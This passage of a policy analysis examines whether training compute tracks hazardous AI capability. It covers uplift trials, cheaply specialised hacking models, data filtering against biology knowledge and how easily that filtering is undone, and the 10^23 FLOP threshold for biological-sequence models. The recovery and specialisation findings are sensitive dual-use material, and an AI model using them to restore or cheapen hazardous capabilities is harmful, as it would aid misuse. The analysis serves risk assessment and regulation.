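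Tests can also stop being informative. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI notes that models quickly reach the top scores on biology benchmarks. It concludes that these tests are not strong evidence that amateurs could build weapons, largely because they are uninformative either way. Epoch AI still considered Anthropic justified in adopting stricter precautions.

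Others argue that the laboratory trial understates what current models can do. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), work by SecureBio and RAND, reviewed participants' conversations with the models. The mid-2025 models used in the trial frequently gave incorrect advice, including on which materials to use, whereas 2026 models were more accurate. Incorrect advice, as well as a lack of hands-on skill, therefore held participants back.

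Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills and that inexperience is a weak protection.

The pattern of successes in Hong and colleagues' trial gives this argument some support. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Participants had more trouble with a task that depended on choosing the right materials, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. The AI group placed its first orders sooner but was no more likely to order correctly. Better advice should help most with steps like choosing materials.

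More accurate advice does not guarantee more successes. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more were not clearly more successful, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit. AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Neither comparison shows whether using AI more helps, because participants chose how much to use the model, and more capable or persistent people may have used it differently.

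The tests probably overstate how much a novice can achieve, and the 2025 trial probably understates how much a 2026 model would help with steps that depend on information. No known laboratory trial has used 2026 models throughout or measured how much AI helps trained biologists, who could judge its advice better than novices. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models. If about 6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

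## Experiments in training for or against one hazard

Developers can change what a model can do in one domain while leaving most of its other abilities alone. Extra training on hacking exercises makes a model better at hacking, and removing hazardous biology from its training data makes it worse at virology. Because such training deliberately separates hazardous ability from general ability, the cost of a hazardous capability could fall at a different rate from the cost of general performance.

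Specialising a model takes little extra compute because the base model can already read, plan and write code. The extra examples may come from people or, through distillation, from a stronger model. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) reports that Cisco's security model, Foundation-Sec-8B, was made by continuing to train Llama 3.1 8B on 5.1 billion tokens of security text. By the 6 × N × D approximation, this added about 2.4 × 10^20 operations to the roughly 7.2 × 10^23 used to train the base model. That is an increase of 0.03%, so the two models would fall on the same side of almost any compute threshold.

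### Models trained for hacking

In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. Organisers seldom keep these systems running, so the researchers started from solutions contestants had published. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 played the contestant and another imitated the system's responses. The researchers kept 9,464 of these simulated attempts and trained each model on them twice. For the model with 32 billion parameters, the training took at most 1.2 × 10^20 operations, less than one A100 chip could perform in a week at its full rated speed.

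The trained 32B model solved 108 of 323 exercises, up from 71 before training. Zhuo and colleagues consider its performance comparable to that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved about 12 more, and DeepSeek-V3.

Training examples from working systems may help more than simulated ones. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of up to 9.9 percentage points on the same three sets of exercises after training on only 486 attempts, each checked on a real system.

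A successor from August 2026 started from a much larger model. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned public records of software flaws into tasks that a program can check, and had GLM-5.2 attempt them. They then trained Qwen 3.5 on the successful attempts and named the result OpenAegis. On CyberGym, the test of reproducing known flaws, OpenAegis solved 58.1% of tasks within an hour each, while GLM-5.2 solved 43.3%. OpenAegis could outperform GLM-5.2 because it was trained only on successful attempts, and because GLM-5.2 had followed a written procedure for analysing flaws when it produced them.

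| Specialist | Test | Base model | Specialist | Larger general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-Zero 32B | Hacking exercises | 22.0% | 33.4% | 37.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Security knowledge questions | 60.8% | 69.1% | 69.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Matching flaws to their causes | 53.1% | 75.3% | 68.4% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| OpenAegis (397B) | CyberGym | 29.6% | 58.1% | 51.7% (Kimi K2.7, 1 trillion parameters) |

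The Foundation-Sec scores come from the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a later version with added reasoning training. *Antares* (2026), which studies small models that locate vulnerable code, also concludes that training for the task matters more than parameter count.

### What specialising saves

Cyber-Zero tested several sizes of the same model, which allows a rough estimate of the saving. The trained 8B model solved 23.2% of the exercises, slightly more than the untrained 32B model's 22.0%. The training therefore raised the score about as much as a fourfold increase in size. If both models write equally long answers and the price of a token is proportional to size, the trained 8B model costs a quarter as much to run. If Alibaba trained both original models on the same amount of text, the 8B model also took a quarter of the training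 compute, because the Cyber-Zero training added a negligible amount.

At Ho and colleagues' rate of 6x a year for training compute, a fourfold saving equals about nine months of general progress. At Roodman and Bye's average price decline of 13x a year, it equals six and a half months. The size of the saving depends on the base model. In the older Qwen2.5 family, the same examples brought the 7B model just past the 14B one, a saving of a little over twofold.

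The saving appears larger on knowledge tests. Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning roughly matched a model almost nine times its size, which would be equivalent to over 14 months of progress in training compute. But answering questions about attacks is very different from carrying one out.

The share of attempts that succeed also matters to an attacker. OpenAegis succeeded about twice as often as its base model, so if an attempt costs the same with either, each success costs half as much. Cyber-Zero's training raised the 32B model's success rate from 5.0% to 17.5% on professional-level exercises and from 65.9% to 82.4% on those written for schools. Zhuo and colleagues observe that training added fewer percentage points on the professional exercises, but on the same assumption about cost, it cut the cost of a success 3.5-fold there and only 1.25-fold on the school exercises. The professional set has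 just 40 exercises, so the 3.5-fold figure reflects an increase from two successes to seven.

Some efficiency gains require no training, so they don't appear in a count of training compute. When Yang and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 their written procedure, its CyberGym score rose from 43.3% to 46.5% even though they cut the time limit from 60 minutes to 15. The actual reduction in time is probably less than fourfold, because some attempts under the 60-minute limit may have finished early.

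### Whether the gains carry over

Zhuo and colleagues excluded solutions from the contests they used for testing, so the Cyber-Zero models improved on exercises they had not seen, though these were of the same kind as the training exercises. The gains also depended on variety in the training examples. The 14B model scored 60.4% on the school-level exercises before this training, 58.2% after training on examples from a tenth of the contests, and 73.6% after training on examples from all of them.

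Specialising a model in a neighbouring field can make it worse at hacking. Zhuo and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to repair software. The 32B version solved 12.7% of the hacking exercises, while a general model of the same size and generation solved 23.2%. The 7B version solved none, largely because it no longer followed instructions properly. These results are stronger evidence of careless specialisation than of a gap between hacking and programming, and both models recovered after training on the Cyber-Zero examples.

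OpenAegis offers less evidence of carry-over. Yang and colleagues report results only on CyberGym, and some of their training tasks came from OSS-Fuzz, the public bug-finding programme that also supplied CyberGym's flaws. In CyberGym, the model receives a description of a flaw and has to make the program crash. It does not have to find an unknown flaw, take control of a machine or move through a network. Specialising may therefore have made only one step of an attack cheaper.

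Specialized training seems to weaken a model's other abilities only slightly. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) gives a general benchmark score of 0.593 for Foundation-Sec-8B and 0.617 for its base model. A loss this small matters little to someone who wants only the hazardous skill, but it makes the general score an even less reliable measure of what the model can do.

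The room for improvement may differ by hazard. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated that in the worst case, the biology scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would rise clearly, its cyber scores would hardly rise, and the model would be below o3 overall.

### Removing hazardous biology before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach and filtered documents about hazardous biology out of the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from the unfiltered data. For the others, the researchers filtered the data using a list of key terms and, in some cases, a small classifier that reviewed the documents the list had caught. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. Filtering added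 less than 1% to the training compute, even with the classifier.

The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, little better than the 46% scored by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models scored clearly lower than the unfiltered one. On a stricter version of the test, in which a model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on general knowledge, common sense or reading.

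The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models also remained after O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, whereas this test ran for 10,000. But 305 million tokens is only 0.06% of the models' original training data, so the experiment's minimum for the cost of restoring the knowledge is low compared with the cost of training a new model.

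Recovery can be much faster by other measures. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous field and filtered medical documents out of the training data of models with up to a billion parameters. The largest model needed only about 0.1 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Actively training against medical text during pretraining raised this about 20-fold, to 2.1 million tokens. These figures are consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn a field's vocabulary and style, which lowers its prediction error, long before it learns enough facts to pass an exam. The durability of filtering therefore depends heavily on what researchers count as recovery.

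#### Information supplied at run time

Filtering training data removes hazardous knowledge from a model, but the model can still use that knowledge when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested the models with and without a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Another safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, made it harder for models to use the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried.

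O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could look up easily found information without the model. But in Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices who had only the internet scored far below experts on practical virology questions, which suggests that a filtered model that could search well might still help them. The model would have to find the right source first, though, and the filtering experiment supplied it.

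#### How much filtering adds to the cost

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured the effect of filtering in compute. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, again with medicine as the stand-in. For each filtered model, they calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, removing whole documents made training about 30 times less efficient on medicine, and removing individual words and phrases made it more than 7,000 times less efficient.

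If general progress reduced these requirements by 6x a year, it would take about 1.9 years to make up for a 30-fold loss and 4.9 years for a 7,000-fold one. These long delays apply to a developer who keeps filtering. Someone who adds the missing text back may need far fewer resources, and someone training a new model for harmful purposes would not filter.

A single good specialist model is enough to reduce the lowest price at which a hazardous capability is available, whereas filtering raises that price only if the developers of all the cheap, capable models do it. Filtering has the same problem in biological-sequence models, whose developers have sometimes left out viral data, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes.

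### A one-off shift and a faster yearly decline

Suppose that a cyber score takes C operations to reach with a general model today, that this falls by a factor of f each year, and that specialising divides it by s. After t years, a specialist needs

C / (s × f^t).

If s stays the same, the specialist's cost falls at the general rate, a factor of f each year. If s grows by a factor of g each year, the cost falls by a factor of f × g each year.

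The table uses f = 6 and sets the general model's starting cost at 100. In the second and third rows, someone trains the first specialist during the first year, which cuts the cost fourfold.

| Compute for the same cyber score | Start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General models only | 100 | 17 | 2.8 | 0.46 |
| Specialist, saving stays fourfold | 100 | 4.2 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
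| Specialist, saving doubles each year after that | 100 | 4.2 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

In the second row, the cost falls 24-fold in the first year and 6-fold in every later one. A study that covered only the first year would report that cyber-offence was getting cheaper four times as fast as general ability, and a forecast that extended that rate would be wrong by a factor of 16 two years later. In the third row, the rates do differ, at 12x a year for cyber-offence and 6x for general ability. The first year looks the same in both rows, so a single specialist is not enough to distinguish them.

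Filtering works the same way with s below one. It makes a given level of knowledge more expensive to reach, and if algorithmic gains help filtered and unfiltered training equally, that cost then falls at the general rate. In Rathi and Radford's results, however, the loss of efficiency grew with model size. Higher levels of knowledge would then carry a larger extra cost than lower ones, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models would widen at the frontier as developers scaled them up. The cost of reaching any one level could still fall at the general rate.

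Cyber-Zero comes closest to testing whether the saving from specialising grows, because the researchers used the same examples on two generations of base model.

| Exercises solved | Qwen2.5, untrained | Qwen3, untrained | Qwen2.5, trained | Qwen3, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B or 8B | 10.8% | 13.3% | 16.8% | 23.2% |
| 14B | 14.9% | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| 32B | 23.2% | 22.0% | 27.9% | 33.4% |

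From one generation to the next, the untrained models improved by about 2 points on average and the trained ones by about 5. Better base models may therefore gain more from the same specialised training, which would make s grow. But the difference is only nine or ten exercises per model, and it reverses at 14B. CTF-Dojo used far fewer examples, which also suggests that specialised methods are improving, but the added training already cost so little that reducing its cost further hardly changes the total.

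The saving may also shrink, because companies now train their general models on cyber tasks, and these models learn much of what a specialist would have learned. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in the same month as OpenAegis and reported a much higher CyberGym score. The set-ups differ, and GLM-5.3 is probably much more expensive to run, but a specialist that is a few months ahead of larger models can lose its lead when the next ones are released.

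No published experiment has tracked how much specialised training reduces the compute needed for long enough to show whether that reduction changes over time. Researchers could test this by training each year's new base models on one fixed set of examples and recording how much compute the general and specialised versions need to reach the same score on private tests. Until then, the measured reductions of roughly two- to ninefold are best treated as a head start of several months to a little over a year.

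## Biological-sequence models and the 10^23 FLOP threshold

Biological-sequence models are narrow from the start because they learn mainly from DNA, RNA or protein data instead of text. The cost of training them to a given level of ability therefore need not follow the cost for language models. The US executive order of October 2023 set a compute threshold specifically for them, and no other type of narrow model is known to have had its own legal threshold. This makes them a good test of whether training compute can identify a specific hazard.

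### How the models learn

A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid, and DNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide. Developers train a biological-sequence model to predict hidden parts of natural sequences, much as they train a language model to predict text. Nobody has to label the data, because the hidden part is the correct answer. To predict well, the model must learn patterns that evolution has left in the sequences. *AI for Biologists* (2026) gives the example of pairs of amino acids that tend to mutate together because they touch in the folded protein.

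Some models predict a protein's shape, as AlphaFold does. Others predict which molecules bind to each other or which stretches of DNA control genes, and some generate new sequences. The categories overlap because researchers often fine-tune a general-purpose sequence model for a particular task by training it further on a smaller set of examples.

A model can also estimate the effect of a mutation without any further training. It assigns a probability to every amino acid at every position, and the usual score for a mutation is

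ln p(mutated sequence) − ln p(natural sequence).

A score near zero suggests that the mutation makes little difference, and a strongly negative score suggests that it damages the protein. If the model gives the natural amino acid a probability of 0.30 and its replacement 0.03, the score is ln(0.03/0.30), or about −2.3. Researchers call this task fitness prediction and use it to study disease and design drugs, but biosecurity researchers worry about the related ability to predict how changes to a virus would affect its behaviour.

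### The order's two thresholds

Section 4.2(b) of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Companies training models above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. Until official testing standards existed, those results had to include any tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop.

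The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. The two thresholds applied only until the Secretary had defined those conditions.

Section 4.2 does not explain the thousandfold gap. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted at the time that the lower number meant more oversight for biological models, but it reported no reason for the gap either, and no published one is known. A plausible explanation is that biological models were much smaller. Even in 2026, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts the largest biological training runs about two orders of magnitude below those of frontier language models. If that was the reason, each threshold was set to match the size of the models in its field, and the gap doesn't indicate how dangerous 10^23 operations of biological training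 might be.

The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size could in principle perform 10^23 operations in 17 minutes, but would need more than 11 days for 10^26. Biological models could therefore pass the 10^23 threshold on clusters far too small for the order to cover. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company BioMap trained xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model well above that threshold, on 768 A100 chips. Their combined peak speed is about 2.4 × 10^17 operations per second, roughly 1/400 of the cluster threshold.

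The reporting duty applied to companies. This mattered more in biology than elsewhere because universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, according to Epoch AI, although companies produce many of the most prominent ones. Read literally, the duty would not have required a university to report a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP.

### Which models came near the line or crossed it

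In early 2024, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* compared nearly a hundred models with the new 10^23 FLOP threshold. Only xTrimoPGLM-100B clearly exceeded it. Training this 100-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^23 operations, roughly as many as GPT-3 had taken three years earlier. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

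Later models used more training compute. The largest version of ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, took about 10^24 operations. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion base pairs, according to BioAtlas' *AIDO Cell 1.0*. The 6 × N × D approximation gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations for Evo 2.

| Model | Learns from | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the threshold |
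|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | proteins | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
| ESM3, largest version | proteins | about 10^24 | 10 |
| Evo 2, 40B | DNA | about 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 |
| ProGen3, 46B | proteins | at most 4.1 × 10^23 | at most 4 |

The figure for ProGen3 is an upper limit because the model is sparse and uses only some of its parameters for each token. If it used fewer than a quarter of them, its training compute would have been below the 10^23 FLOP threshold.

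Epoch AI found in its first analysis that training compute for biological models had grown 8x to 10x a year over six years. In a later analysis of only the four largest models at each date, it found that growth had slowed. Compute for the leading protein and DNA language models had grown 3.7x a year since about May 2021, with an interval of 2.0x to 6.0x. Compute for specialised models such as AlphaFold had grown 2.2x a year since about May 2022. If a developer's largest model used a tenth of the 10^23 FLOP threshold and its training compute grew 3.7x a year, it would cross the threshold in about 21 months.

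### What "primarily" leaves out

A model could be trained on every known protein sequence and still not count as primarily biological. Epoch AI estimated that public databases held about 7 billion protein sequences, or 1.4 trillion tokens at an average of 200 amino acids each. A language model trained with 10^25 operations typically learns from about 10 trillion tokens, so the proteins would make up only 14% of its data. Training on that share would still take 1.4 × 10^24 operations, which is 14 times the biological threshold and more than twice the total used for xTrimoPGLM-100B. The developer would not have had to report the model as long as the whole run used less than 10^26 operations.

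Experts disagreed about whether the biological threshold covered Galactica, a language model for science that took more than 10^23 operations to train and learned partly from protein and DNA databases. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* counts it among three models above the threshold, along with xTrimoPGLM-100B and ESM3. Epoch AI thinks it probably fell outside, because most of its training data was text.

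Section 4.2(b) does not specify whether a fine-tuned model's compute includes the compute used to train the model it started from. If not, almost any specialised tool would fall below the 10^23 FLOP threshold. Of the 1,196 biological models in Epoch AI's 2026 database, 253 started from an existing model, and 58 of those built on ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta.

### Whether more compute brings more ability

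A compute threshold works only if larger training runs produce more capable models, and in protein fitness prediction they often don't. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared model predictions with 154 laboratory experiments from ProteinGym, a benchmark of measured mutation effects. The ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters did better than the one with 15 billion. The paper also cites earlier results in which the 3-billion-parameter version of xTrimoPGLM beat the 100-billion one, and ProGen3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters beat those with 10 billion and 46 billion. *ProGen2* (2022) had already reported that performance peaked at 764 million parameters.

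Hou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to overconfidence. If a large model recognises a protein so well that it gives the natural amino acid at every position a probability of 0.981 and each of the 19 alternatives 0.001, every mutation gets the same score of about −6.9, and the scores don't distinguish harmless mutations from harmful ones. At the opposite extreme, a model that has learned nothing also fails, because it gives all 20 amino acids a probability of 0.05 and every mutation scores zero.

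Predictions were best between these extremes, when a model gave the natural amino acids a probability of about 0.3. In that range, ESM-2 models of all sizes did about equally well. For PTEN, a much-studied human protein, the 150-million-parameter model's scores correlated at 0.55 with measured effects on cell growth. The correlation was below 0.3 for both the smallest model, with 8 million parameters, and the largest, with 15 billion.

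arogozhnikov (2026) summarises a similar analysis by Pascal Notin, one of ProteinGym's creators. Performance levelled off above 1 billion parameters and declined above 5 billion, in several families of model. Simple methods that combined a protein's three-dimensional structure with the sequences of its relatives beat models with billions of parameters. Evo 2 was near the bottom of the leaderboard, even though it took more compute than any other model in the table above.

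Good fitness prediction already required less than 10^23 FLOP before the threshold existed. Meta published the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 in 2022, and even the 15-billion-parameter version was trained with less compute than that. The threshold never covered good fitness prediction, so better algorithms could not have reduced its coverage of this ability.

Other abilities do improve with model size. Hou and colleagues note that larger models are better at predicting hidden amino acids and at modelling structure. In *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, larger ProGen3 models generated viable proteins from a wider range of families. In *Transfer learning on protein language models improves antimicrobial peptide classification*, accuracy also rose with model size. According to Epoch AI, xTrimoPGLM-100B beats ESM-2 15B on most benchmark tasks.

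*ProGen2* qualifies its own finding with evidence, though only suggestive, that its larger models did better on sequences far from any natural one. Compute may therefore be a fair guide to how wide a range of proteins a model can design, but a poor guide to how well it predicts the effects of small changes to known proteins. A regulator would have to decide which of these abilities the threshold is meant to catch.

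If overconfidence causes the decline in fitness prediction, developers might find a way to correct it, and larger models could then outperform smaller ones again. The results so far apply to current training methods.

### An efficiency gain from one matched pair

AMPLIFY, a protein model from the research institute Mila and the drug company Amgen, allows a rough estimate of how fast protein-model training becomes more efficient. Mila's *Is Bigger Always Better?* reports that AMPLIFY competes with ESM-2 15B, and beats it on some tasks, with 43 times fewer parameters and 17 times less training compute. Mila estimates that ESM-2 15B cost over $1 million to train, and a seventeenth of $1 million is about $59,000.

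Meta published ESM-2 in mid-2022 and AMPLIFY followed in September 2024, about 2.2 years later. The annual factor is therefore

17^(1/2.2) ≈ 3.6.

That rate is slower than the 6x a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, and close to the older estimate of 3x. The threshold-crossing formula, t = ln(C/T) / ln f, gives the time until the compute needed for an ability drops below 10^23 operations.

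| Compute the ability takes today | Years to fall below 10^23 at 3.6x a year | Years at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^23 (as for xTrimoPGLM-100B) | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10^24 (as for ESM3) | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 2.2 × 10^24 (as for Evo 2) | 2.4 | 1.7 |

At either rate, within two and a half years models trained below the threshold would be able to do anything that only the largest biological model can do today.

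But the 3.6x figure depends heavily on using ESM-2 15B as the starting point. The 650-million-parameter ESM-2 came out at the same time and was better at fitness prediction. It has 23 times fewer parameters than the 15B model, so it took 23 times less compute if both were trained on the same number of tokens, and over 11 times less if the smaller one was trained on twice as many. AMPLIFY's saving on fitness prediction relative to this smaller model would be at most about 1.5-fold over the whole period, or 1.2x a year. Most of the 17-fold saving might therefore come from the oversized starting model rather than from progress.

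Other pairs give much larger savings. In *Cramming Protein Language Model Training in 24 GPU Hours*, Frey, Joren and colleagues trained a 67-million-parameter model on one chip in a day and found that it performed comparably to a far larger one. They say that training leading models such as ESM-2 takes hundreds of thousands of chip-hours, and even 100,000 would be about 4,000 times as long as their run. In *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, a 35-million-parameter model predicted sequences about as well as ESM-2 15B, which has over 400 times as many parameters. Spread over two years, a 400-fold saving is 20x a year and a 4,000-fold saving is 63x a year.

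Estimates for protein models range from almost no progress to more than 60x a year, depending on the task and the two models compared. The AMPLIFY figure also comes from the model's own developers. They credit part of the gain to better data, because earlier models had trained on many outliers and on sequences that were not real proteins. Developers can clean up such a database only once, so they may not be able to repeat this gain. Estimating the rate reliably would require testing many models on the same private tasks and recording the least compute that had reached each score by each date.

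### Data as the scarcer input

Epoch AI concludes from its 2026 database that the availability and quality of data seem to limit biological AI more than compute does. It adds that compute may matter even less for abilities related to misuse.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reviews results from two models whose developers left viral data out of training. ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related benchmarks when its developers excluded viral proteins. Evo 2, trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group of organisms that includes animals and plants), did poorly at fitness prediction for viruses that infect humans.

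Evo 2 is the more informative case for evaluating a compute threshold. Its training used 22 times the order's biological limit, so it would have met the criterion, yet it was weak in the area that presumably motivated that limit. A much smaller model trained on viral data could have been stronger in that area while staying far below the limit.

Once a model's weights are public, others can undo the exclusion of data by training the model on what was left out. Black and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the data proposal, fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral sequences and found that its predictions improved on unseen viral sequences. Epoch AI makes the same point about open-weight models in general. The protection therefore depends on how hard the missing data is to get.

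For plain sequences, that difficulty is small. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public stock of protein sequences was nearly ten times what the largest training runs had used, and that the number of DNA sequences in the GenBank database was growing 31% a year, doubling every 2.6 years. Laboratory measurements are much scarcer. The main database of experimentally determined protein structures was growing only 6.5% a year, doubling every 11 years. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues name the lack of functional data, which record what a sequence does, as a current barrier to more capable models.

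*Data-optimal scaling of paired antibody language models* describes antibody models as limited mainly by data, and estimates that matching the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 would take about 5.5 million paired antibody sequences. If a hazardous ability depends on measurements like these, its cost will fall about as fast as the cost of making them, regardless of progress in training algorithms.

AI can sometimes generate the missing data, though. When Epoch AI counted them, researchers had determined about 213,000 protein structures by experiment. AlphaFold's public database held 214 million predicted structures, about a thousand times as many, and developers now train other models on such predictions. This approach may not work for predicting what a virus does in a living host, which is much harder than predicting a protein's shape. Automated laboratories could also make experimental measurements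 cheaper.

Extra data does not always help either. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) found that more training data still improved protein predictions, but not steadily. The content of the data matters more than the amount, so the number of training sequences would probably be as crude a measure of ability as the number of operations.

#### The proposal to control new pathogen data

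Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting new biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest level covers the vast majority of data and carries no restrictions. Each higher level covers data that could teach a model more about what makes viruses dangerous, and the highest covers data on changes that make viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous. To use the most sensitive data, approved researchers would send their code to a secure facility and receive only results that had been checked. At a recent conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls in principle.

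The proposed data restrictions have an advantage over a compute threshold because they do not automatically weaken when better algorithms make training 6x more efficient. Better algorithms might still reduce how much data a model needs, which could make the restrictions less effective.

The proposal's main weakness is its assumption, which Bloomfield and colleagues state openly, that a model needs functional data about viruses to gain the most worrying abilities. Several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and many of those sequences are already public. If models can generalise from ordinary sequences, the controls would restrict data that a dangerous model doesn't need. The controls would also hinder some legitimate research, so Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen causing a major outbreak.

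### Hazard ratings and training compute

The most direct test of a compute threshold would compare expert ratings of how dangerous each biological tool is with the compute used to train it, but no known study has done this. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published such ratings in their 2025 Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. They judged 23% of the leading tools to have high potential for misuse, and just over 60% of those were fully open source.

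Missing data would make the comparison difficult. Epoch AI has compute estimates for only a small subset of the 1,196 models in its database, and an earlier version had them for 163 of 361. Compute is harder to estimate for biological tools than for language models because the tools use so many different designs.

Indirect evidence suggests that the two rankings would differ considerably. The index groups tools by what they do, such as designing viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells) or predicting pathogen properties. Many tools for such tasks are specialised, and the leading specialised protein models use about a tenth as much compute as the leading protein language models. Where Epoch AI could estimate training compute, it ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 operations, so a threshold of 10^23 covers only the top of the range. Halstead also expects compute to be less closely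 linked to risk for biological tools than for chatbots, because biological tools vary so much, but calls it an open question how well compute indicates risk.

A regulator cares about the most dangerous models. Several of these could fall below the 10^23 FLOP threshold even if training compute and hazard had a high rank correlation across hundreds of mostly harmless models.

### After the order's revocation

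Pannu and colleagues note that the duty to report models above either threshold ended when the order was revoked in January 2025. By then, developers had trained DNA models using more than 10^23 operations.

No later law or bill is known to set a compute threshold specific to biology. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews legal thresholds for training compute, lists the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold as in force and the US order as revoked. Recent US biosecurity efforts have concentrated on screening DNA orders instead. In May 2026 NTI described the first serious bipartisan bill to require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Screening applies whether or not the customer used AI, so cheaper training does not weaken it directly. It might become less effective if design tools could produce harmful sequences that resemble no known pathogen, and Halstead argues that screening would then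 have to improve along with the tools.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also use 10^23, but for a different purpose. They treat training compute above 10^23 operations as one sign that a model is general-purpose, provided that it can generate language, or images or video from text. The developer of such a model has some basic duties, and the much heavier duties for systemic risk begin at 10^25 operations. *Thomson* (2026) describes two language models trained with 1.6 × 10^23 and 4.6 × 10^23 operations, both above the first threshold and far below the second.

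A model that outputs only protein or DNA sequences would not normally meet the European criterion, however much compute it used. Halstead concludes that the AI Act does not currently cover biological tools and that it is unclear whether any could count as general-purpose. A system that combined a chatbot with advanced biological abilities would be easier to bring under the Act. Pannu and colleagues add that the Act exempts models used exclusively for scientific research, as many biological models are.

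### Lower, capability-based or data-based triggers

Lowering the threshold would be the simplest change. A threshold of 10^22 operations would have covered more than a dozen additional models in 2024. But each tenfold reduction would offset only 1.8 years of efficiency gains if training becomes 3.6x more efficient a year, and 1.3 years at 6x. A lower threshold would also cover many university groups whose models pose little risk, while a dangerous tool trained with 10^20 operations would still fall far below it.

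A compute threshold does have practical advantages, because a developer can calculate training compute before training begins and a regulator can check it without running a dangerous experiment. *Beyond Training* still describes compute thresholds as useful for a first screening of general models. Among biological models, they could at least identify the largest general-purpose sequence models, which other developers are likely to build on.

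A rule based on capabilities would address the concern more directly than a compute threshold. Pannu and colleagues argue that evaluators should first look for abilities that could contribute to a pandemic, and test for them before a model's release. They prefer this to a list of regulated pathogens because a list can't anticipate new threats. Such a rule would cover models of any size, and efficiency gains would not weaken it.

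Dangerous abilities are harder to test for in biological tools than in chatbots. An evaluator can check a chatbot's explanation of known methods against what experts already know, but finding out whether a biological tool can produce a dangerous new design might require making and testing the design, which Halstead considers too dangerous and too expensive. Halstead suggests that governments instead regularly review the published literature for signs of dangerous abilities. This is much safer, but it works only after publication, when the model may already be available for download.

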